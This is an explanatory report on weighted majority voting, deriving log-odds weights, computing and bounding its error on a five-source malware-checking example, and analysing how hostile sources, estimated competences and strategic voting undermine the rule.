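# Weighted majority voting when some sources are hostile: how the error behaves

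## What is weighted majority voting, and why are its weights log-odds?

Weighted majority voting is a rule for turning several conflicting reports into one decision. Sources that are right more often get larger weights, and the rule picks the option whose supporters have the largest total weight. Crowdsourcing companies use it to choose a label when their workers disagree, and engineers use it to combine sensor readings or the predictions of an ensemble of classifiers. Online rating and trust systems also use it, according to Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*.

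Suppose someone is deciding whether a phone app is malware before installing it. Wang, Muller and Sun use a similar example to introduce their terms in *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*. The two *options* are "is malware" and "is not malware", and exactly one is correct. The person asks several *sources*, which may be people, devices, accounts or models. Each source names one option, which is its *report* (Wang and colleagues call it feedback). A source's *competence*, p, is the probability that it names the correct option when no attacker controls it.

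Suppose five sources check an app for malware. One is a security scanner with competence 0.95, and the other four are experienced users with competence 0.7 each. The scanner reports malware but all four users report that the app is clean, so it is not obvious whom to believe.

The most basic way to decide is by simple majority, which is weighted majority voting with all the weights equal. Here the users' answer wins, four to one.

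The classic argument for counting votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes an odd number of sources choosing between two equally likely options, each independently correct with the same probability p, called its competence. If p is above 1/2, adding sources makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability tends to 1. If p is below 1/2, it tends to 0. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) give a short proof of the increase in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. Two added sources can change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by one vote. They change it if both are correct when that majority is wrong, or both are incorrect when it is right, and the first case is more likely when p is above 1/2. Accuracy rises quickly with group size. At competence 0.8, the majority is right 89.6% of the time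 with three sources, 96.7% with seven and 99.3% with thirteen.

Counting votes equally wastes information when the sources differ in competence, meaning their probability of being right. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the 0.9 members gives the right answer with probability 0.900, while simple majority gives it with probability 0.877. Weights of 1/3 for each strong member and 1/9 for each weak one raise this to 0.927. Under those weights, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when they disagree. The weak members therefore improve the group's accuracy, even though each is far less accurate than the best member, provided they decide only when the strong ones disagree.

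### Deriving the weights

Shapley and Grofman's weights of 1/3 and 1/9 work, but they look like a guess. The general rule for choosing weights comes from comparing how probable the reports would be under each option.

Assume that the two options are equally likely before any report arrives, and that the sources err independently. If the app really is malware, then every source that reported "malware" was right, which has probability p for that source, and every source that reported "clean" was wrong, which has probability 1 − p. Independence means these probabilities multiply. For the panel's split, with the scanner against the four users:

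probability of these reports if the app is malware = 0.95 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.0077

probability of these reports if the app is clean = 0.05 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.0120

If the two options were equally likely before the reports, then by Bayes' theorem the ratio of these two numbers is also the ratio of the options' probabilities after the reports. The odds that the app is clean are then about 1.56 to 1.

Now write the same ratio for any set of reports. Each source on the "malware" side contributes p to the top and 1 − p to the bottom, so it multiplies the ratio by p/(1 − p), its odds of being right. Each source on the "clean" side divides the ratio by its own p/(1 − p). The scanner's factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each user's is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

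ln(ratio) = (sum of w over sources reporting "malware") − (sum of w over sources reporting "clean"), where w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The ratio favours malware exactly when this difference is positive, meaning the "malware" side has more total weight. Choosing the side with more total weight is weighted majority voting, and each source's weight w is the log-odds of that source being right.

The log-odds weight is zero at p = 1/2, because a source no better than a coin toss carries no information. The weight grows slowly at first, then without limit as p approaches 1. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds more weight (1.65) than going from 0.5 to 0.8 (1.39). A source that never erred would have infinite weight and would rightly settle every decision alone, but if a source were wrongly assumed to be infallible, the other sources could not correct its errors.

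The logarithm can have any base, because changing the base multiplies every weight by the same constant. Bai and colleagues use base 10, as do Shapley and Grofman, although they label their figures base e.

### Why no other rule does better

A decision rule picks an option for each possible pattern of reports. For a given pattern, the chance of error is the probability that the other option is correct. Weighted majority voting with log-odds weights always picks the more probable option, so it has the smallest possible error for every pattern. Since the overall error is an average over patterns, no other rule can have a lower one, including rules that don't use voting.

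*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) proves the same result differently. Any set of reports is compatible with two cases. Either the sources on one side were all correct and the others all wrong, or the reverse. The log-odds rule is right in the more probable case, and every rule must be wrong in one of the two. The paper also notes that the formula is known in machine learning as naive Bayes.

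The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and the rule often carries their names. They had committees in mind, and one of their opening examples is a firm managed by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) recount in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that Shapley proved it separately in 1979, prompted by Grofman's example of the five-member group above. Shapley and Grofman later learned that the mathematics had appeared in work on pattern recognition and automata theory going back at least to 1961.

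When all the competences are equal, the weights are equal too, and the rule becomes simple majority voting. Simple majority is therefore optimal in the case Condorcet studied. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses this result to justify taking a simple majority vote among repeated answers from a single language model.

### The five-source panel

The scanner's weight is ln 19 ≈ 2.944. Each user's is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847, so the four users together have 3.389. Three kinds of split can put the scanner in the minority or close to it:

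| Split | Weight on the scanner's side | Weight on the other side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone against four users | 2.944 | 3.389 | The users |
| Scanner and one user against three | 3.792 | 2.542 | The scanner's side |
| Scanner and two users against two | 4.639 | 1.695 | The scanner's side |

The scanner's answer wins if at least one user agrees with it and loses if all four users oppose it. Weighted voting therefore differs from simple majority only when exactly one user agrees with the scanner, and from always following the scanner only when all four users oppose it. In these close cases, the scanner and one user are right with probability about 0.78 against the other three, and the four users are right with probability about 0.61 against the scanner.

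Different sets of weights can produce the same decisions. Giving the scanner three votes and each user one picks the same winner as the log-odds weights in every split. Shapley and Grofman make this point about their own group, where weights of 1/3 and 1/9 work as well as the log-odds weights because the same coalitions win under both. The log-odds formula is distinctive because it works for every group. A source's weight depends only on its own competence, so a decision maker can compute it once and keep it as other sources come and go.

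A source's influence also depends on the other sources' weights. With competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the weights are 0.201, 0.405 and 0.847, so the third source outweighs the other two combined and always decides the outcome. If the first source's competence rises to 0.65, its weight becomes 0.619. Any two sources then outweigh the remaining one, so the best rule is simple majority, and the third source no longer decides alone even though its weight has not changed.

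If there are more than two options, and a source that errs is equally likely to name any of the wrong ones, its weight becomes ln(mp/(1 − p)), where m is the number of wrong options. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) applies this version to panels of language models. The formula adds the same ln m to every source's weight, which brings the rule closer to a plain count. With four options, three of the panel's users who agree on an answer outweigh the scanner, whereas with two options all four must agree. Agreement is better evidence when there are more ways to be wrong, because independent errors are then spread over more answers.

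The other extension concerns sources with competence below 1/2, whose log-odds weights are negative. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, points out that a negative weight amounts to reversing the source's vote. Reversal is sound when a source is wrong by accident. Bai and colleagues prefer to ignore all sources with competence below 1/2, because a malicious source that knows its vote will be reversed can do harm by telling the truth.

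### What the derivation assumes

The argument used four conditions:

1. The decision maker knows each source's competence.
2. The sources err independently of one another.
3. The two options are equally likely before the reports arrive.
4. A source's competence does not depend on the rule the decision maker uses.

*The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* states the theorem for voters with known abilities who vote independently on two symmetric alternatives. The symmetry condition is usually left unstated, though Grofman and colleagues come close to stating it when they require stable competences.

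The assumption of equal starting odds is the easiest to drop. If the prior probability of malware is π, Bayes' theorem adds the term ln(π/(1 − π)) to the "malware" side. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows this in a derivation for language models acting as judges. The sources' weights stay the same. If one app in a hundred is malware, the extra term is −4.595, and the panel should call an app malware only if the scanner and at least three of the users flag it. Similarly, if wrongly clearing an app does more damage than wrongly blocking one, the decision maker should require a larger majority before clearing it.

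In practice, people usually don't know the sources' competences, so they estimate them from past performance and put the estimates into the formula, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does with language models' accuracy on training questions. Wrong estimates can change which answer wins. Bai and colleagues describe three sources with true competences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, which a decision maker estimates as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. The third source should outweigh the other two combined, but under the estimated weights they outweigh it.

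The weighted majority algorithm of Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth has a similar name but starts with no knowledge of the sources' competence. It runs over many rounds and cuts a source's weight by a fixed factor each time the source errs. Berend and Kontorovich stress that its setting is much more adversarial and that its weights and guarantees are different. In this report, weighted majority voting means making a single decision with weights fixed in advance.

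The derivation depends most on independence, because without it the probabilities do not multiply. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group whose members have competence 0.6 but who each copy an opinion leader, also of competence 0.6, with probability 0.2. About 68% of the group is right when the leader is right, but only 48% when the leader is wrong. The majority is therefore right as often as the leader, and the other members add nothing, however many there are. If they had all judged for themselves, the majority would almost always have been right.

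When sources are dependent, the best rule may not be a weighted vote at all. Shapley and Grofman imagine three sources. One is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and each of the others is right with probability r. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. Simple majority succeeds with probability r², but a rule that follows a two-to-one majority and opposes a unanimous one succeeds with probability r² + (1 − r)². No choice of weights can reproduce that rule, because adding a supporter to an option can only help it in a weighted vote. In a footnote, they suggest that this situation could arise if a malicious opponent had just enough resources to deceive or bribe one voter.

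Ordinary sources satisfy the last condition, so it is easy to overlook. A scanner, for example, misses the same malware whether or not the votes are weighted. But Wang and colleagues observe that a malicious source can choose its report after studying the rule. Its probability of telling the truth then depends on the weights, so there is no fixed p from which to compute its weight.

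## How often does it err when no source is hostile?

Any set of reports is consistent with two patterns of right and wrong sources, each the reverse of the other. Weighted majority voting chooses the more probable pattern, so it errs when the other one is true. The panel's five sources have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, which form 16 opposite pairs.

Adding up the smaller probability from each pair gives the exact error. Berend and Kontorovich (2015) prove this formula in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier* for any number of independent sources with known competences. The table applies it to the panel, grouping the pairs by how many users agree with the scanner.

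| Split | Pairs | Probability that the scanner's side is right | Probability that the other side is right | Error of weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone against four users | 1 | 0.0077 | 0.0120 | 0.0077 |
| Scanner and one user against three | 4 | 0.0718 | 0.0206 | 0.0206 |
| Scanner and two users against two | 6 | 0.2514 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 |
| Scanner and three users against one | 4 | 0.3910 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
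| All five agree | 1 | 0.2281 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The last column adds up to 0.0457, so weighted voting errs 4.6% of the time. Simple majority follows the three users in the second row, so that row contributes 0.0718 instead of 0.0206 and the total error rises to 9.7%. Always following the scanner gives an error of 5.0%. Weighting therefore halves the error of simple majority, but adding the four users' votes to the scanner's lowers the error by less than half a percentage point.

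### Bounds on the error

The number of pairs doubles with every added source. Fifty sources with different competences have about 560 trillion pairs, so researchers have looked for formulas that bound the error without listing every pair.

Berend and Kontorovich's bounds depend on a single number, the committee potential Φ, which is the sum over sources of (p − 1/2)·w. It equals the average weight held by the sources that are right, minus half the total weight. The panel's total weight is 6.33, so the rule errs when the sources that are right hold 3.17 or less. On average they hold 5.17, so Φ is about 2.0. The scanner contributes 1.33 of this and each user 0.17. The scanner's contribution is nearly eight times a user's, although its weight is only three and a half times as large.

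Berend and Kontorovich prove that

3 / (4[1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)]) ≤ error ≤ exp(−Φ/2).

The upper bound on the error comes from the probability that the weight of the correct sources falls at least Φ below its average. This is usually bounded with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent quantities strays far from its average. It gives exp(−2Φ²/Σw²), where Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. For the panel, this bound is 50%. If one source's competence approaches 1 while the others stay fixed, the true error approaches zero, but Hoeffding's bound approaches e^(−1/2), or about 61%.

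Hoeffding's inequality does badly here because it uses only the size of each weight. The scanner's large weight could move the total a long way, and the inequality ignores the fact that the scanner is almost always right. The Kearns–Saul inequality takes the competence into account. For a quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, it states that for every t

(1 − p)e^(−tp) + p·e^(t(1−p)) ≤ exp( t²·(2p − 1) / (4 ln(p/(1 − p))) ).

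Both inequalities limit how much each source adds to an exponent, and a lower limit gives a tighter bound. Hoeffding's limit is w²/8 per source, which is 1.08 for the scanner and 0.090 for a user. When the weights are log-odds, the logarithm in the Kearns–Saul inequality cancels one factor of w and leaves a limit of (p − 1/2)·w/2, which is 0.66 for the scanner and 0.085 for a user. Almost all of the improvement comes from the scanner. The Kearns–Saul limits add up to Φ/2, which gives the bound exp(−Φ/2). Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul stated the inequality in 1998, and Berend and Kontorovich gave the first rigorous proof in 2013.

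The proof of the lower bound uses the pairs again. The total weight of the right sources minus that of the wrong ones averages 2Φ, with variance at most 4Φ. By Chebyshev's inequality, this difference lies within 4√Φ of its average at least three quarters of the time. In those cases the more probable pattern of a pair is at most exp(2Φ + 4√Φ) times as probable as its opposite, which limits how small the less probable pattern's share of the pair's probability can be.

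The bounds put the panel's error between 0.005% and 37%, a range too wide to predict how well the panel will do. Its exact error is 4.6%. The bounds are useful for large groups, because they show that the error goes to zero if and only if Φ grows without limit. They also show that a very weak source adds little. A source with competence 0.51 contributes 0.0004 to Φ, so it takes more than 400 of them to match one of the panel's users.

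No formula based on Φ alone could be accurate for every group. A single source with competence 0.984 has a Φ of about 2.0 and is wrong 1.6% of the time. Twelve sources with competence 0.7 each have almost the same Φ, but their vote is wrong 7.8% of the time if a coin toss settles ties.

### Sharper bounds

Later work uses the individual competences instead of condensing them into Φ. Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, credit Gao and colleagues (2016) with an upper bound on the error of half the product of 2√(p(1 − p)) over all the sources, where p is a source's competence. A source that is right half the time contributes a factor of 1, each of the panel's users contributes 0.92, and the scanner contributes 0.44. The upper bound for the panel is 15.4%, and the corresponding lower bound is 2.8%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* derives the same upper bound for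 panels of language-model judges.

This bound is more practical for planning. Doubling the panel to two scanners and eight users would lower the bound from 15.4% to 4.7% and the exact error from 4.6% to 1.4%.

Kontorovich and Avital also cover options that are not equally likely, and sources that miss malware at a different rate than they raise false alarms. Their upper bound is loose when one option is rare. If one app in a hundred is malware, it bounds the panel's error rate at 3.1%, although calling every app clean would be wrong only 1% of the time. The best rule errs about 0.8% of the time.

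Two papers from September 2026 approach the error through the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here the two distributions are those of the reports when the app is malware and when it is clean. If malware and clean are equally likely, the best rule is right with probability (1 + distance)/2, so the distance measures its advantage over a coin toss. The distance for the panel is 0.91.

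Computing this distance exactly is #P-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that is correct up to a constant factor for any independent sources. Smirnov independently found one for sources that choose between two reports, in *TV between Bernoulli products, up to constants* (2026). When each source's probability p of being correct is the same under both options, the distance is roughly the square root of the sum of (2p − 1)², capped at 1.

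That result is most informative for sources that barely beat guessing. For a hundred sources with competence 0.51, the formula gives 0.2 and the true distance is about 0.16, so the group is right about 58% of the time. Four times as many sources would roughly double the group's advantage over guessing. For the panel, the formula reaches its cap and adds nothing to the 2024 bounds.

These bounds all assume that the sources err independently. A bound in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) replaces that assumption with a measurement of how often pairs of sources err together. If we draw two sources at random, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights, the error of the weighted vote is at most four times the probability that both are wrong. For the panel this gives about 24%, which is looser than 15.4%, but the bound would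 still hold if the users copied one another. When the pairwise error rates are estimated from a sample of labelled cases, the bound needs an extra term that shrinks as the sample grows.

### When the competences are estimates

So far the decision maker has known each source's true competence. In practice, they might estimate it by p̂, the fraction of m test questions with known answers that the source gets right. Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule is then best for every possible set of true competences, and study two ways of setting the weights.

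In the low-confidence regime, each source answers few test questions, and the number per source, m, can be as small as 1. Each source gets the weight p̂ − 1/2, which is roughly proportional to the log-odds weight near 1/2 and stays finite when a source gets every question right. But with one question each, the panel would err about 24% of the time, far more often than simple majority. A source that fails its only question gets a negative weight, which reverses its later reports. The rule can still succeed in a large group. For sources with competence 0.7, the bound for this regime guarantees an error below 5% once there are about 235 of them, even with one question each.

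In the high-confidence regime, the estimates are close enough to the truth to use directly in the log-odds formula. Reaching it takes more questions when a source rarely errs, such as a scanner that is wrong once in twenty, because the decision maker has to see enough of its mistakes to estimate its weight. Berend and Kontorovich's guarantee requires m·min(p, 1 − p) to exceed a threshold that depends on the precision wanted. To get all the panel's weights within 0.1 of their true values with 99% probability, it requires about 36,000 questions for each user and 217,000 for the scanner. Even with that many questions, their bound on the panel's error is 47%.

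There is also a version that doesn't require knowing the true competences. The decision maker computes Φ from estimated competences and decides only if Φ is large enough. For five sources and a 10% limit on the chance of deciding and being wrong, each source needs 2,500 questions and the estimated Φ must be at least 6. The panel's true Φ is 2, so the decision maker would almost always decline to decide.

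Far fewer questions are enough in simulations. Berend and Kontorovich tested a group of one nearly perfect source, two moderately good ones and two close to guessing. Log-odds weights based on estimated competences beat the other estimated weights from about 13 questions per source onward. When they drew the competences at random between 0 and 1, these weights needed about 60 questions to overtake the low-confidence ones.

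A Bayesian weight removes the need to choose between the two regimes. If every competence between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, a source that gets k of m questions right has weight ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)). A source with ten correct answers out of ten gets a weight of 2.40 instead of infinity, and an untested source gets zero. This weight gives the lowest average error when the assumption about competence is correct. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* uses the same formula to weight language-model judges.

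If the sources are independent, a decision maker may be able to estimate their reliability without any questions with known answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* estimates it from how often language models agree with one another. Nine small models combined this way answered 76.9% of 1,560 benchmark questions correctly, which was 2.0 points more than the best single model and not significantly different from the score with weights fitted to the correct answers. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that if forecasters are conditionally independent, roughly 1/ε² past cases are enough to learn a way of combining their forecasts that comes within ε of the best rule. If they can be correlated in any way, the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of forecasters.

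### How much do wrong estimates cost?

Bai and colleagues ask whether using estimates of competence misleads a decision maker about their own accuracy. They call an estimate *unbiased* if the sources given that estimate have, on average, a true competence equal to it. Suppose each source has an estimated competence of 0.7, but is equally likely to have a true competence of 0.5 or 0.9, independently of the others. The decision maker would calculate an error of 4.6% from the estimates, and their actual error would average exactly 4.6%.

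The result holds however widely the true competences vary. When the estimates are fixed, the rule's answer depends only on the reports. Its accuracy is therefore linear in each source's true competence, so the effects of competences above and below the estimate cancel.

The decision maker would still do better with the true values, because they could give more weight to the 0.9 users and ignore the 0.5 ones. Bai and colleagues bound this loss. If each true competence lies within δ of its estimate p̂, then

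loss in accuracy ≤ (expected error / 2) × (sum over sources of δ/(1 − p̂)).

For the panel with δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.8 percentage points, and a tighter version is 3.0, but the largest possible loss is about 0.5 points. The bound is loosest for very reliable sources, because their 1 − p̂ is small.

Their simulations use four sources with competences of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, and 100,000 runs. Spreading the true competences more widely around fixed estimates left the average accuracy unchanged, as the theorem predicts, but spreading the estimates around fixed true competences lowered it. In other numerical experiments, the loss shrank towards zero as δ did. It hardly changed with the number of sources, which the researchers found counterintuitive.

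Small mistakes in estimating one source's competence often have no effect on accuracy, which changes only when a different side wins some split. For example, the panel makes the same decisions for any estimate of the scanner's competence between about 0.85 and 0.96. Bai and colleagues find that overestimating a source usually does more harm than underestimating it, so they advise erring on the low side. They suggest that an overrated source sways many decisions, while an underrated one matters mainly when the vote is close.

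This finding comes from the four-source example, not a general proof. The panel's users fit the pattern. Rating one user at 0.93 raises the error to 8.4%, but rating that user at 0.55 raises it only to 5.0%. The pattern reverses for the scanner. Rating it at 0.99 gives an error of 5.0%, because the panel then always follows it, while rating it at 0.8 turns the rule into simple majority, with an error of 9.7%. Underrating the best source can therefore raise the error more than overrating it.

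### What "unbiased" requires

The fraction of test questions a source gets right can fail Bai and colleagues' condition even though it is unbiased in the usual statistical sense, meaning that over many tests it averages out to the source's true competence. For example, sources that answer their only test question correctly all get an estimate of 1, but their average competence is lower. The Bayesian weights meet the condition if the assumption behind them is right, because they are the log-odds of (k + 1)/(m + 2), which is then the average competence of sources with that test result.

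The true competences must also vary independently around the estimates. Suppose the four users are either all at 0.5 or all at 0.9, with equal probability. Each estimate of 0.7 is still right on average, but the panel's error rises from 4.6% to 6.2%, because the error increases more when all the users are weak than it decreases when they are all strong.

Random estimation errors can satisfy these conditions because they don't depend on the decision being made. An attacker, however, can choose when an estimate will be wrong. If a source tells the truth 19 times in 20, an estimate of 0.95 is accurate across all its reports. But if the attacker saves the lie for one important decision, the source's chance of telling the truth on that decision is zero. The attacker can also have several sources lie about the same app, so that all their estimates are too high at once.

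## Why does the rule assume there are no attackers?

The log-odds formula needs a value for each source's competence before anyone sets the weights. An honest source has one, which Bai and colleagues describe as intrinsic to the source. A *hostile source* is one whose report is chosen by an attacker who knows the rule. It has no value that can be set in advance, because how often it tells the truth depends on its weight.

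Suppose an attacker has taken over the panel's scanner and the decision maker knows it. If the scanner's weight is positive, the attacker lies, so the scanner is never right and its weight should have been negative. If the decision maker makes the weight negative, the attacker tells the truth, and the weight should have been positive. Only a weight of zero avoids this problem, because the attacker then gains nothing from either report.

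The decision maker usually doesn't know which sources are hostile. Suppose a user has competence 0.7 and a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control. The user's reports will be right 63% of the time if the attacker always lies when in control, and 73% of the time if the attacker always tells the truth. The attacker can therefore set the correct log-odds weight anywhere from 0.53 to 0.99 by choosing how often to lie.

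### A rule and its reverse

Wang and colleagues show the same problem with three sources and three options (A, B and C), of which A is correct. Source 1 is honest and reports A. Sources 2 and 3 are hostile. Source 2 has reported B, and source 3 has not reported yet.

| Rule | Decision after A, B, A | Decision after A, B, B | What source 3 reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | B | B, wrong |
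| Reversed | B | A | A | B, wrong |

The original rule follows the majority in both patterns, so source 3 reports B. A decision maker who expects this might do the opposite of what source 3 suggests, but then source 3 truthfully reports A, and the reversed rule leads to the wrong decision.

In this situation, the reports A, B, B have probability 1 under the original rule and 0 under the reversed rule. The derivation of the log-odds weights started from the probability of the reports under each option. With a hostile source, that probability is undefined until someone specifies the attacker's strategy, and the attacker can choose that strategy after seeing the rule.

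Ignoring source 3 and answering A to both patterns would work here. But the same reports could arrive when B is correct and only source 2 is honest, and then A would be wrong. The decision maker has to judge which sources are more likely to be honest, and Wang and colleagues base their guarantees on that question.

Another approach is to assume that attackers follow a particular strategy. Wang and colleagues describe a defence by Restuccia and colleagues for crowdsensing, which collects readings from many people's devices. The defence covers attackers who report reliably with a fixed probability, those who alternate between reliable and unreliable reports, and those who all give the same false report. Once the strategy is fully specified, every set of reports has a probability again, so there is a best rule, but it is best only against attackers who behave as assumed. Muller, Wang and Sun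 (2020), in *Provably Robust Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Sources of Information*, warn that a model can look accurate against the attacks its designers tested and still be open to manipulation.

### Error, bias, strategic voting and hostility

Many wrong reports don't involve an attacker. Wang and colleagues call a source honest if its report depends on neither the decision rule nor what attackers do. An honest source can still make mistakes, and the log-odds formula was designed for those mistakes.

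An honest source can also be biased, meaning that it errs more often in one direction. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give the example of a doctor whose test is positive for most patients who have a condition but also for many who don't. Ben-Yashar (2024), in *Manipulations in Democracy?*, considers judges who used to be prosecutors and are better at recognising guilt than innocence. In the paper's example, each of three judges is right with probability 0.9 if the defendant is guilty and 0.6 if innocent.

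The log-odds method can correct for this bias by giving each judge two weights. A vote to convict gets ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 and a vote to acquit gets ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. One vote to acquit outweighs two to convict, so the best rule convicts only if all three judges vote to convict. If guilt and innocence are equally likely, this rule is right 83.3% of the time, compared with 81.0% for simple majority. The correction works because the judges' bias stays the same when the rule changes.

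The same judges may have a reason to vote against their own opinion, even though they all want the right verdict. Under simple majority, a judge's vote matters only when the other two disagree. A judge who believes the defendant is guilty can reason that, when the others disagree, two opinions favour guilt and one favours innocence. For these judges, that combination makes innocence more likely than guilt. If one judge therefore always votes to acquit, the group's accuracy rises from 81.0% to 82.5%. But if all three do so, they acquit everyone and are right only half the time.

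Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) made this problem central to jury theory in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, which showed that honest voting may not be a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied the idea to juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. A juror's vote then matters only if everyone else votes to convict, which is evidence of guilt, so a juror with doubts may vote to convict anyway. They found that the unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

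*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports evidence of this behaviour in groups of three or six people who faced a similar decision. Under a unanimity rule, many of them voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence.

Strategic voting of this kind need not be harmful. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) proves that when members of a large electorate can coordinate, in equilibrium they almost always reach the decision the majority would want if everyone knew the facts.

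The best weighted rule also removes the incentive to vote strategically. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that if everyone wants the right decision and the rule is optimal for honest votes, no single voter can improve the outcome by voting differently. If someone could, the designer could have made the rule more accurate by building in the same change, so the rule wouldn't have been optimal. In the three-judge example, requiring all three votes to convict gives each judge a reason to vote honestly.

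This proof fails for a hostile source because the attacker wants the decision to be wrong. A large weight makes an honest source more useful, but it also gives more influence to an attacker who controls the source. A true report doesn't show that a source is honest, either. If the reports are A, A and B and the correct option is A, one or both of the sources that reported A could be hostile.

To keep their model simple, Wang and colleagues assume that honest sources never err. They suggest allowing for honest mistakes by raising the probability that a source is hostile. This is safe but pessimistic, because it treats a source that is wrong by accident 30% of the time like one that an attacker controls 30% of the time.

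### What an attacker may be able to do

Attackers differ in what they can do to the reports and in what they need to know to do it well.

| Power | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | Chooses what the sources under their control report | The rule and the correct option, plus the honest reports to tell when a lie will change the decision |
| Altering reports | Changes honest sources' reports before they reach the decision maker | The rule and the contents of the reports |
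| Withholding reports | Blocks or delays honest sources' reports | The rule and the contents of the reports, although knowing the sender is enough to silence a source with a large weight |
| Adding accounts | Creates new sources and writes their reports | The correct option and how the decision maker weights newcomers |

Wang and colleagues study the first power, and assume that the attacker knows both the rule and what the honest sources report. They contrast this with work on partial-knowledge attackers, who see only some of the honest reports. In their model, honest sources never err, so anyone who knows the correct option also knows the honest reports. On the five-source panel, honest sources can err, so an attacker who controls one user and knows that an app is malware can't tell whether a lie will matter without seeing what the others report.

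Altering a report does more damage than withholding it. Suppose the scanner and one user correctly report malware, while the other three users report that the app is clean. The scanner's side wins by 3.792 to 2.542. If an attacker changes that user's report to "clean", all four users oppose the scanner and the app passes. If the attacker only blocks the report, the scanner still wins by 2.944 to 2.542. Blocking a single report would change the decision only if it were the scanner's.

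Distributed computing has a similar distinction between Byzantine faults, which include active lying, and omission faults, in which a message fails to arrive. In a doctoral thesis, Madsen describes how protected hardware can turn Byzantine faults into omission faults. Collaborators in a business process then can't lie about which steps they have taken, but they can still fail to report them.

How much a new account helps an attacker depends on how the decision maker treats untested sources. Simple majority voting gives the account a full vote immediately. Bayesian weighting gives it a weight of zero, so the attacker first has to build up a record of correct answers.

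### Should we assume the attacker knows the rule?

Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a system works. In cryptography, this is known as Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design, as long as the key stays secret. Wang and colleagues take the same view of voting rules. They cite the *Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008), published by the US standards agency NIST, which advises against relying on secrecy.

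It is reasonable to assume that an attacker knows how weighted voting works. The log-odds formula has been public for decades, and an attacker who controls a few accounts can test the weights by submitting reports and watching which decisions change. Salehi-Abari and White note in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* that malicious agents who know how certain trust models work can exploit them by alternating between good and bad conduct.

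Assuming the worst possible attack may be too pessimistic, since few real attackers see every honest report, and those who do can still make mistakes. Wang and colleagues simulated attackers who depart from the worst possible attack with some probability, either independently or all together. The simulations range from attackers who always send the most damaging reports to attackers who always send the most helpful ones, in which case the decision is always correct.

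They reply that the guarantee also covers weaker attackers. Anything an attacker doesn't know or gets wrong can only lower the error below the guaranteed level. A rule designed for a weak attacker has no such guarantee if the attacker is better informed than expected. The objection still has some force, because a rule with the best guarantee may have a higher error than another rule against the attackers that actually appear.

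A reliable limit on attackers' resources may justify a less pessimistic design. Dewan argues in *When Consensus Acquits* that standard jury theory has "assumed the difficulty away" by treating judges' votes as independent. Dewan analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, under which a unanimous vote to convict acquits the defendant. In Dewan's model, someone who has captured the court can easily force every judge to convict, so unanimity is a sign of capture.

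Suppose there are 23 judges, each right with probability 0.7, and a 1% chance that the court has been captured. A 22 to 1 vote for conviction then multiplies the odds of guilt by about 53 million, while a unanimous vote multiplies them by only 1.03. The rule deters capture if controlling the court and also faking a dissenting vote would cost more than the conviction is worth. If faking a dissent cost little, the captor would order one judge to acquit and still get the conviction. The less pessimistic design therefore depends on a fact about costs, which is safer than depending on a guess about how attackers will behave.

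### When there are more than two wrong answers to choose from

With three or more options, an attacker can also choose which wrong option to support. Bai and colleagues give an example with options A, B and C and three sources of competence 0.70, 0.65 and 0.65, whose log-odds weights are 0.85, 0.62 and 0.62. Suppose the strongest source correctly reports A and the other two are wrong. A wins if one of them reports B and the other reports C, but if both report C, then C wins by 1.24 to 0.85.

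In this example, honest sources that choose between the wrong options at random would agree half the time. With ten wrong options they would agree only one time in ten, but attackers can agree every time. An attacker who could choose which wrong option the three sources name, but couldn't make them err more often, would still raise the group's error from 21.6% to 25.9%.

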